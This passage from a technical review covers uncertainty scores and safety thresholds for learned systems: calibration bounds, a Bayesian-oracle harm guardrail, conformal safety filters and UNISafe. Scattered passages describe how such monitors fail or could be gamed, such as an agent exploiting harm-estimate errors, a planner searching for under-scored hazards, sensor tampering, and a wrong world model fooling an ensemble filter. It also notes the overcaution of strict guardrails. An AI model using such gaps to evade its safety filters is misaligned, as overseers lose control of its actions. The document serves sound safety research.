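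Part of the correlation between AU and EU is arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two. Suppose five networks give a class a mean probability of 0.95, so their probabilities for the other class sum to 0.25. EU, measured as MI, is highest if one network accounts for all of that 0.25. Even then, EU is only 0.124 bits, while AU, the average entropy, is 0.162 bits, so AU exceeds EU whatever the networks have learned. Larger ensembles loosen this constraint. With twenty networks and the same mean, one could be certain of the other class and the rest certain of the first, which gives an AU of zero and an EU of 0.286 bits.

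Another approach is to estimate AU and EU by different means. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a score based on an image's distance from the training data, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trains a separate output to estimate AU directly from human disagreement. Removing that output lowered the correlation between estimated AU and human disagreement from 0.785 to 0.356 but did not affect the EU estimate.

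However, a low correlation between AU and EU doesn't prove that EU is useful, because a random number would also have a low correlation with AU. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) also trains AU on a separate target. In one set of tests, the correlation between AU and EU was only 0.17 to 0.21, but the correlation between EU and the model's errors was below 0.03.

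### Testing Q with several labels per input

Several labels for the same input provide information about Q that one label per input cannot. For example, beliefs about the tested coin and the stranger's coin can give the same probability of heads on one toss but different probabilities of two heads in a row. Higher-order calibration uses this difference to test a second-order predictor.

One first groups the inputs for which the predictor outputs the same, or nearly the same, Q. Each input has a fixed θ, but θ can vary within the group, and Q is calibrated if it matches that variation. This gives Q something real to be compared with, which a single input does not. Nobody observes the θs, but if two annotators label each input independently, the chance that both choose class k is

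E[θₖ²] = μₖ² + Var(θₖ)

Pairs of labels are therefore enough to check the epistemic variance of each class. Suppose a group of images has a mean prediction of one half. If Q is uniform, two annotators should disagree on a third of the images. If Q puts all its weight on one half, they should disagree on half of them, and if Q splits its weight equally between zero and one, they should never disagree. With k labels per input, we can check the first k moments of Q, so three labels can also show whether Q is skewed. MI depends on the whole shape of Q, so a few labels per input can only narrow the range of values it could take.

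The test can require a lot of data when Q is narrow. If Q is uniform on [0.3, 0.7], the expected rate of disagreement is 47.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if θ is always one half. It takes about 1,400 images with two labels each for this gap to reach twice the standard error.

A reasonable predictor can also fail the test. Suppose a thousand coins come from one mint and all have the same unknown bias. Someone who knows nothing about the mint might give each coin a uniform Q. If the coins are fair, two tosses of the same coin will differ half the time, instead of the third of the time implied by Q, and the test will reject Q as too wide. The test checks whether Q matches the variation among inputs that the predictor treats alike, and an unknown bias shared by all the coins produces no such variation.

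Repeated labels must also be independent draws from the same θ. Annotators who share a misconception will agree too often, which makes θ look closer to 0 or 1 than it is. Several doctors can grade one retinal photograph, but repeated labels aren't always available, since a patient's disease takes only one course and a robot can't repeat a collision under identical conditions. A predictor that is calibrated on familiar images may be miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones, because calibration within a group is checked only on inputs from the population that supplied the labels.

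## Choosing a score for a safety threshold

Several labels per input can show whether Q is roughly right, but a deployed system must also decide when to stop. Usually, the system acts while its epistemic score is below a cut-off, and otherwise stops, defers to a person or refuses. If Q is accurate, a low score means that the true probability of harm is probably close to the forecast. The forecast probability can still be high, though. For example, a robot whose models all predict the same collision has no epistemic uncertainty about it.

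### What a score below the cut-off implies

Let r be the probability of a harmful event, such as a collision, under θ, and let r̄ be the average of r under Q. The chance of harm from a single action is r̄, however dispersed Q is, just as the tested coin and the stranger's coin offer the same bet on one toss. Dispersion matters when r itself must stay below a limit, perhaps because the robot will repeat the action thousands of times. We then need to know how likely r is to exceed r̄ by some margin t. Standard inequalities bound this probability for each of the main scores.

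For variance, the bound is Cantelli's inequality. If v is the variance of r under Q,

Q(r ≥ r̄ + t) ≤ v/(v + t²)

For example, if r has a standard deviation of 0.01, it exceeds its mean by 0.03 or more with probability at most 0.1. If the harmful event covers several classes, v must be the variance of their total probability, which can be larger than the sum of the class variances.

The bound for MI takes two steps. Pinsker's inequality states that the squared total variation distance between two distributions is at most half their KL divergence in nats. The gap between r and r̄ is never larger than the total variation distance between θ and the mean prediction, and MI is the average KL divergence, so the average of (r − r̄)² is at most MI/2. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, which gives

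Q(|r − r̄| ≥ t) ≤ MI/(2t²)

For the distance score, Markov's inequality alone gives a bound. The score is the average distance of θ from the best single forecast, so the probability that r differs from that forecast's harm probability by t or more is at most EU/t. The probability that r exceeds r̄ by t or more is also at most EU/t.

The harm probabilities of any two members of a credal set differ by at most the credal width, so if the forecast is in the set, no member's harm probability exceeds the forecast's by more than that width. The score of González-García and colleagues is half the width, so twice their score gives the same bound.

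Suppose the forecast of harm is 0.01, and r should exceed 0.05 with probability at most 5 per cent. These are the highest scores for which the bounds guarantee this:

| Score | Highest acceptable value |
|---|---|
| Variance of r | 0.000084 |
| MI | 0.00016 nats |
| Distance score | 0.002 |
| Credal width | 0.04 (no member then exceeds 0.05) |

Such cut-offs would stop most systems almost all the time. Toure and Stephens found two average MI values for pretrained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the lower was 0.0045 nats, 28 times the limit in the table.

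The bounds are also loose, because each must hold for every Q with the same score. For example, if Q is a two-class Dirichlet with parameters (9.9, 0.1) and the unlikely class is the harmful one, the probability under Q that r exceeds 0.05 is about 6 per cent. The variance bound is 36 per cent, the distance bound is 25 per cent, and the MI bound is above 100 per cent, which makes it useless. Markov's inequality applied to the forecast alone gives 0.01/0.05, or 20 per cent, which is tighter than all three and requires no epistemic score. When Q is available, it is therefore better to calculate the tail probability directly than to infer it from a score.

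All of these bounds are relative to Q or the credal set, so an unfaithful Q invalidates them however low the score. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses a model can represent.

### Two inputs with the same epistemic uncertainty

Suppose the probability of harm is either 0 or 0.02 for input A, and either 0.49 or 0.51 for input B, with even odds in both cases.

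| Quantity | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of harm | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Variance of r | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Distance score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credal width | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MI (nats) | 0.0070 | 0.0002 |

A causes harm 1% of the time and B 50% of the time, but no cut-off on variance, distance or width can stop B and accept A. Mutual information (MI) can give a worse result, since a cut-off of 0.001 nats would stop A and accept B.

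Total uncertainty, the entropy of the forecast, is 0.056 nats for A and 0.693 for B, so it separates the two. But it fails on an input whose harm probability is either 0.98 or 1, which has the same entropy as A because near-certain harm is as predictable as near-certain safety. The epistemic score derived from 0–1 loss also ranks B above A, at 0.01 against zero, but only because B's two possible harm probabilities lie on either side of one half. If they were 0.89 and 0.91, B's score would also be zero.

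A score matched to the actual decision avoids these errors. Suppose the harm is a loss of 1 and stopping is a loss of 0.015. The system should then act on A, where the expected loss from acting is 0.01, and stop on B. If it could learn r first, it would act on A when r is 0 and stop when r is 0.02, which would lower the expected loss to 0.0075. Learning r for B would change nothing. In this decision, the forecast of harm determines whether to act. The epistemic score of 0.0025 for A is the reduction in expected loss from learning r first, and so the most loss worth accepting to learn it.

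### Testing the risk directly

A safety threshold therefore needs a test of r, whichever epistemic score is used with it. The simplest test accepts an action if the mean r̄ is below a limit L. This is the right test for a single action if Q is trustworthy and L reflects the losses from wrong decisions, but the mean can hide disagreement. If nine networks predict a 0.001 probability of harm and a tenth predicts 0.4, r̄ is 0.041, so the action passes a limit of 0.05.

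A tail test accepts the action only if Q(r > L) is at most some small β. Equivalently, the 1 − β quantile of r must be no higher than L. This quantile is itself a harm probability, so users with different limits can each compare it with their own L. With β at 5 per cent, the dissenting network makes the ten-member ensemble fail, because it carries 10 per cent of the weight. In any ensemble of fewer than 20 equally weighted members, a single member above L causes the ensemble to fail the 5 per cent test. For an evidential network, r has a Beta distribution if the harmful event is one class or a group of classes, so standard software can calculate the tail.

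The upper-probability test does not use the weights and requires the harm probability to be at or below L under every member of the credal set. González-García and colleagues show that, for an ensemble, checking the highest of the members' values is enough. All three tests accept A and reject B when L is 0.05. When L is 0.015, the test of r̄ still accepts A, but the other two reject it because r may be 0.02.

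The choice between these tests depends on how one interprets a member that disagrees with the rest. It may be a badly trained network that makes the system stop constantly, or it may be the only one that has learned about the hazard. Using the upper probability avoids missing a hazard that only one member recognizes, but it also lets one bad network keep stopping the system. The tail test responds to such a member only if it has enough weight.

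Upper probabilities are also useful when nobody knows how several risks are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies them to software agents that must follow security policies, with checks that sometimes fail. The method computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the checks are correlated. Suppose a leak requires two checks to fail, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a leak is 0.01 per cent if the failures are independent but 1 per cent if the checks always fail together, so a test that assumes independence could understate the risk a hundredfold.

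For a sequence of actions, the limit must also account for the number of steps. A harm probability of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of harm over the whole sequence, and keeping that chance below 5 per cent requires a probability of about 0.002 per step.

Stopping may carry its own risk, as when a car brakes on a motorway. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if issuing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. If abstaining leaves the probability of harm at 0.49 and acting makes it 0.51, the log-odds rise by only 0.08. If acting raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, they rise by 4.6. A relative test can therefore accept a dangerous action when refusing would barely help. The paper cautions that the threshold needs a separate analysis wherever abstaining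 is itself risky.

### Bounding harm from a posterior over world models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combines the posterior with an upper-probability test. Each hypothesis is a theory of how the world works and gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The goal is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory, which is unknown.

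One bound on the probability of harm uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Given enough independent data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any theory with a higher product must have a higher harm probability than the true theory. The chosen theory's harm probability is therefore a cautious upper bound. But nobody can tell when there is enough data, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because its past actions influence what it sees next.

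Another bound covers dependent data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. An action is acceptable only if its harm probability is below the limit under every theory kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those kept at all times if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability.

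The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never increases on average as data arrive, so the chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also exceeds α, so the true theory remains in the set.

The guarantee can require a very large set. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a δ of 5 per cent requires an α below 0.00005. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died and earned little. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, so the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed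 much like a test of the average harm probability, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes fewer.

In this experiment, the cautious bound had a clear advantage over the average only at settings where it also prevented most useful actions. The average test avoided all deaths at strict limits but allowed many at looser ones. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation the posterior requires and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimate of harm.

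Unlike an average, the set can protect against a first attempt to tamper with the sensors. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. Both make the same predictions for the data until the sensors fail, so no earlier evidence can separate them. If α is small enough, both very probably stay in the set until then, and the guardrail can reject the attempt even if most of the posterior weight is on the wrong theory. This requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

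### Calibrating the cut-off on held-out data

An engineer can also choose a cut-off from past cases instead of deriving it from an inequality. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses it to limit the share of hazardous actions that a filter accepts. The method scores n hazardous actions held out of training. If δ is the acceptable share, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it.

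With 598 hazards and a δ of 2 per cent, k is 11. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so it falls below the eleventh smallest of the old scores with probability at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the probability for a particular set can be higher.

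Only the ranking of inputs matters here, so converting MI from nats to bits changes the cut-off but not the decisions. The guarantee holds even for a useless score. Thresholding a random number would accept 2 per cent of hazards, but also only 2 per cent of safe actions. With a better score, the threshold refuses fewer safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues demonstrated this with a planner that steers a ball through a simulated maze. A block appears at a random place and is visible only to the camera. They trained classifiers to predict contact with the block or a wall from three internal descriptions of the scene, then calibrated each at 2 per cent. The scores therefore estimate risk directly rather than epistemic uncertainty.

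| Internal description | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's, trained jointly on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder, trained on safety labels only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the overall target to within sampling error. But the planner's own description left out the block, so the filter that used it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. It still met the target because it accepted a smaller share of the hazards at the walls. A filter can therefore meet a target for the average hazard and still accept a much larger share of one type. With the filter that used the separate encoder, the planner reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, as many as with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37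 to 6 per cent. With the other two filters, it reached 39 and 32 per cent of the goals.

The guarantee still holds if hazards become more or less frequent, but not if the hazards themselves change. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to actions selected by a planner for future work. A planner that searches until the filter accepts an action may find the hazards whose scores are too low. The method also requires at least 49 recorded hazards for a limit of 2 per cent and 999 for a limit of 0.1 per cent, so it cannot be used for disasters that have never happened.

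One can calibrate a direct test in the same way. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handling a bottle predicts the probability of a spill at each step of a planned movement. It carries out the movement only if the highest of these probabilities is below a conformal cut-off, and otherwise switches to a fallback controller. The highest single-step probability understates the chance of a spill at some point during the movement, but the calibration corrects for this as long as riskier movements generally get higher scores.

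### Safety filters that threshold epistemic uncertainty

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots with a learned world model, which predicts how the scene changes after each action. The filter treats an epistemic uncertainty score above the cut-off as a kind of failure. It learns which states lead inevitably to this or a known failure, and overrides the robot before it reaches them.

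The score comes from an ensemble that predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian. It is MI with ordinary entropy replaced by −ln ∫ p², a form of Rényi entropy that can be computed exactly for a mixture of Gaussians. The score has the same upper bound as MI, ln M, but unlike MI it can be negative. If two networks both predict 12 cm, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 5 cm, the score is −0.64 nats, which is lower than the zero it gives for perfect agreement. A filter that uses this score could therefore miss a strong disagreement about noise.

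Seo and colleagues calibrate the cut-off on ordinary runs because they have no examples of unfamiliar ones. They take a high quantile of the scores within each held-out run, then a high quantile of those values across runs. With both quantiles set at 95 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that a new run from the same distribution will have at least 95 per cent of its steps at or below the cut-off. This limits false alarms. Calibrating on hazards, as in the maze, limits missed hazards instead, and neither guarantee implies the other.

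In a test with a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. Raising the cut-off by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43 per cent, so a small error in calibration can disable such a filter. The main simulation required a robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one:

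| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Known failures and Rényi score | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

Thresholding the Rényi score cut failures by a third compared with a filter for known failures alone, though one attempt in five still failed. The variance score is the variance of the members' mean predictions, which by the law of total variance is the epistemic part of the total variance, although Seo and colleagues describe it as a measure of total uncertainty that mixes in noise. The last two rows therefore compare two epistemic scores. Thresholding the variance score led to slightly fewer failures but left the arm stuck far more often, perhaps because variance does not measure disagreement relative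 to the noise.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system, and that a familiar prediction can still be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) give an example in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model for a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's members had all learned the old speed, so their predictions still agreed, and UNISafe's score stayed below its cut-off until the car crashed.

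An alternative safety filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It forms a region around the next predicted state and acts on the least safe state in that region. Adaptive conformal inference sets the region's size from recent prediction errors, enlarging it after an error falls outside and letting it shrink after an error falls inside. On a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, this filter prevented failures much more often than UNISafe when the camera images arrived late.

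The filter's formal guarantee is weak. With the settings from Cao and Bansal's simulations, it ensures with 95 per cent probability that the observed state falls outside the region in at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/N of steps, where N is the number of steps. For 100 steps, this allows 47 per cent. The guarantee also limits prediction errors, not collisions, and the filter can respond only after an error has appeared. In another simulated task with altered conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because its score kept crossing the cut-off.

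*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also adjusts its threshold during operation, but Cao and Bansal found that the method failed on the slippery road. Adjusting the threshold helps only if the error is measured against the real world, and this method measures the gap between a learned estimate of safety and the target used to train that estimate. Both came from the same faulty world model, so the gap was small.

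*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* calibrates a power-grid controller's epistemic score on held-out states where the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller. It sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share of these states score below it. Raising this share from 10 to 20 per cent reduced use of the fallback optimiser from about three quarters of episodes to 61.5 per cent, while the share of excess cost that the optimiser removed fell by only 6 percentage points. The calibration states came from simulated stress on the grid, so the chosen share may not hold for kinds of stress that the simulations omitted.

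### Scores by purpose

| Purpose | Suitable score | Reason | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one action is too dangerous | Forecast of harm, r̄ | It is the chance of harm under Q | It averages away a dissenting model |
| Keep the true harm probability below a limit | Tail probability or upper quantile of r | It measures the chance of breaking the limit | A small ensemble gives a crude estimate of the tail |
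| Guard against every plausible model | Upper probability of harm | It does not depend on the weights | One bad member can stop the system constantly |
| Defer predictions that are likely to be wrong | Total uncertainty from the task's loss | It estimates the loss from answering | It is low for confident mistakes |
| Decide whether to gather information before acting | Epistemic score from the decision's loss | It measures what knowing θ would save | New data may reveal little about θ |
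| Detect unfamiliar inputs | MI or the distance score | Both did well in benchmarks | Both are low when all models share an error, and MI levels off near ln M |
| Find doubt about a rare, dangerous class | Variance of that class divided by twice its mean | It offsets the suppression of variance near zero | The gain in the retinopathy study disappeared with other sources of Q |
| Notice that the world has changed | Observed prediction error | It does not rely on disagreement between models | It reacts only after an error |
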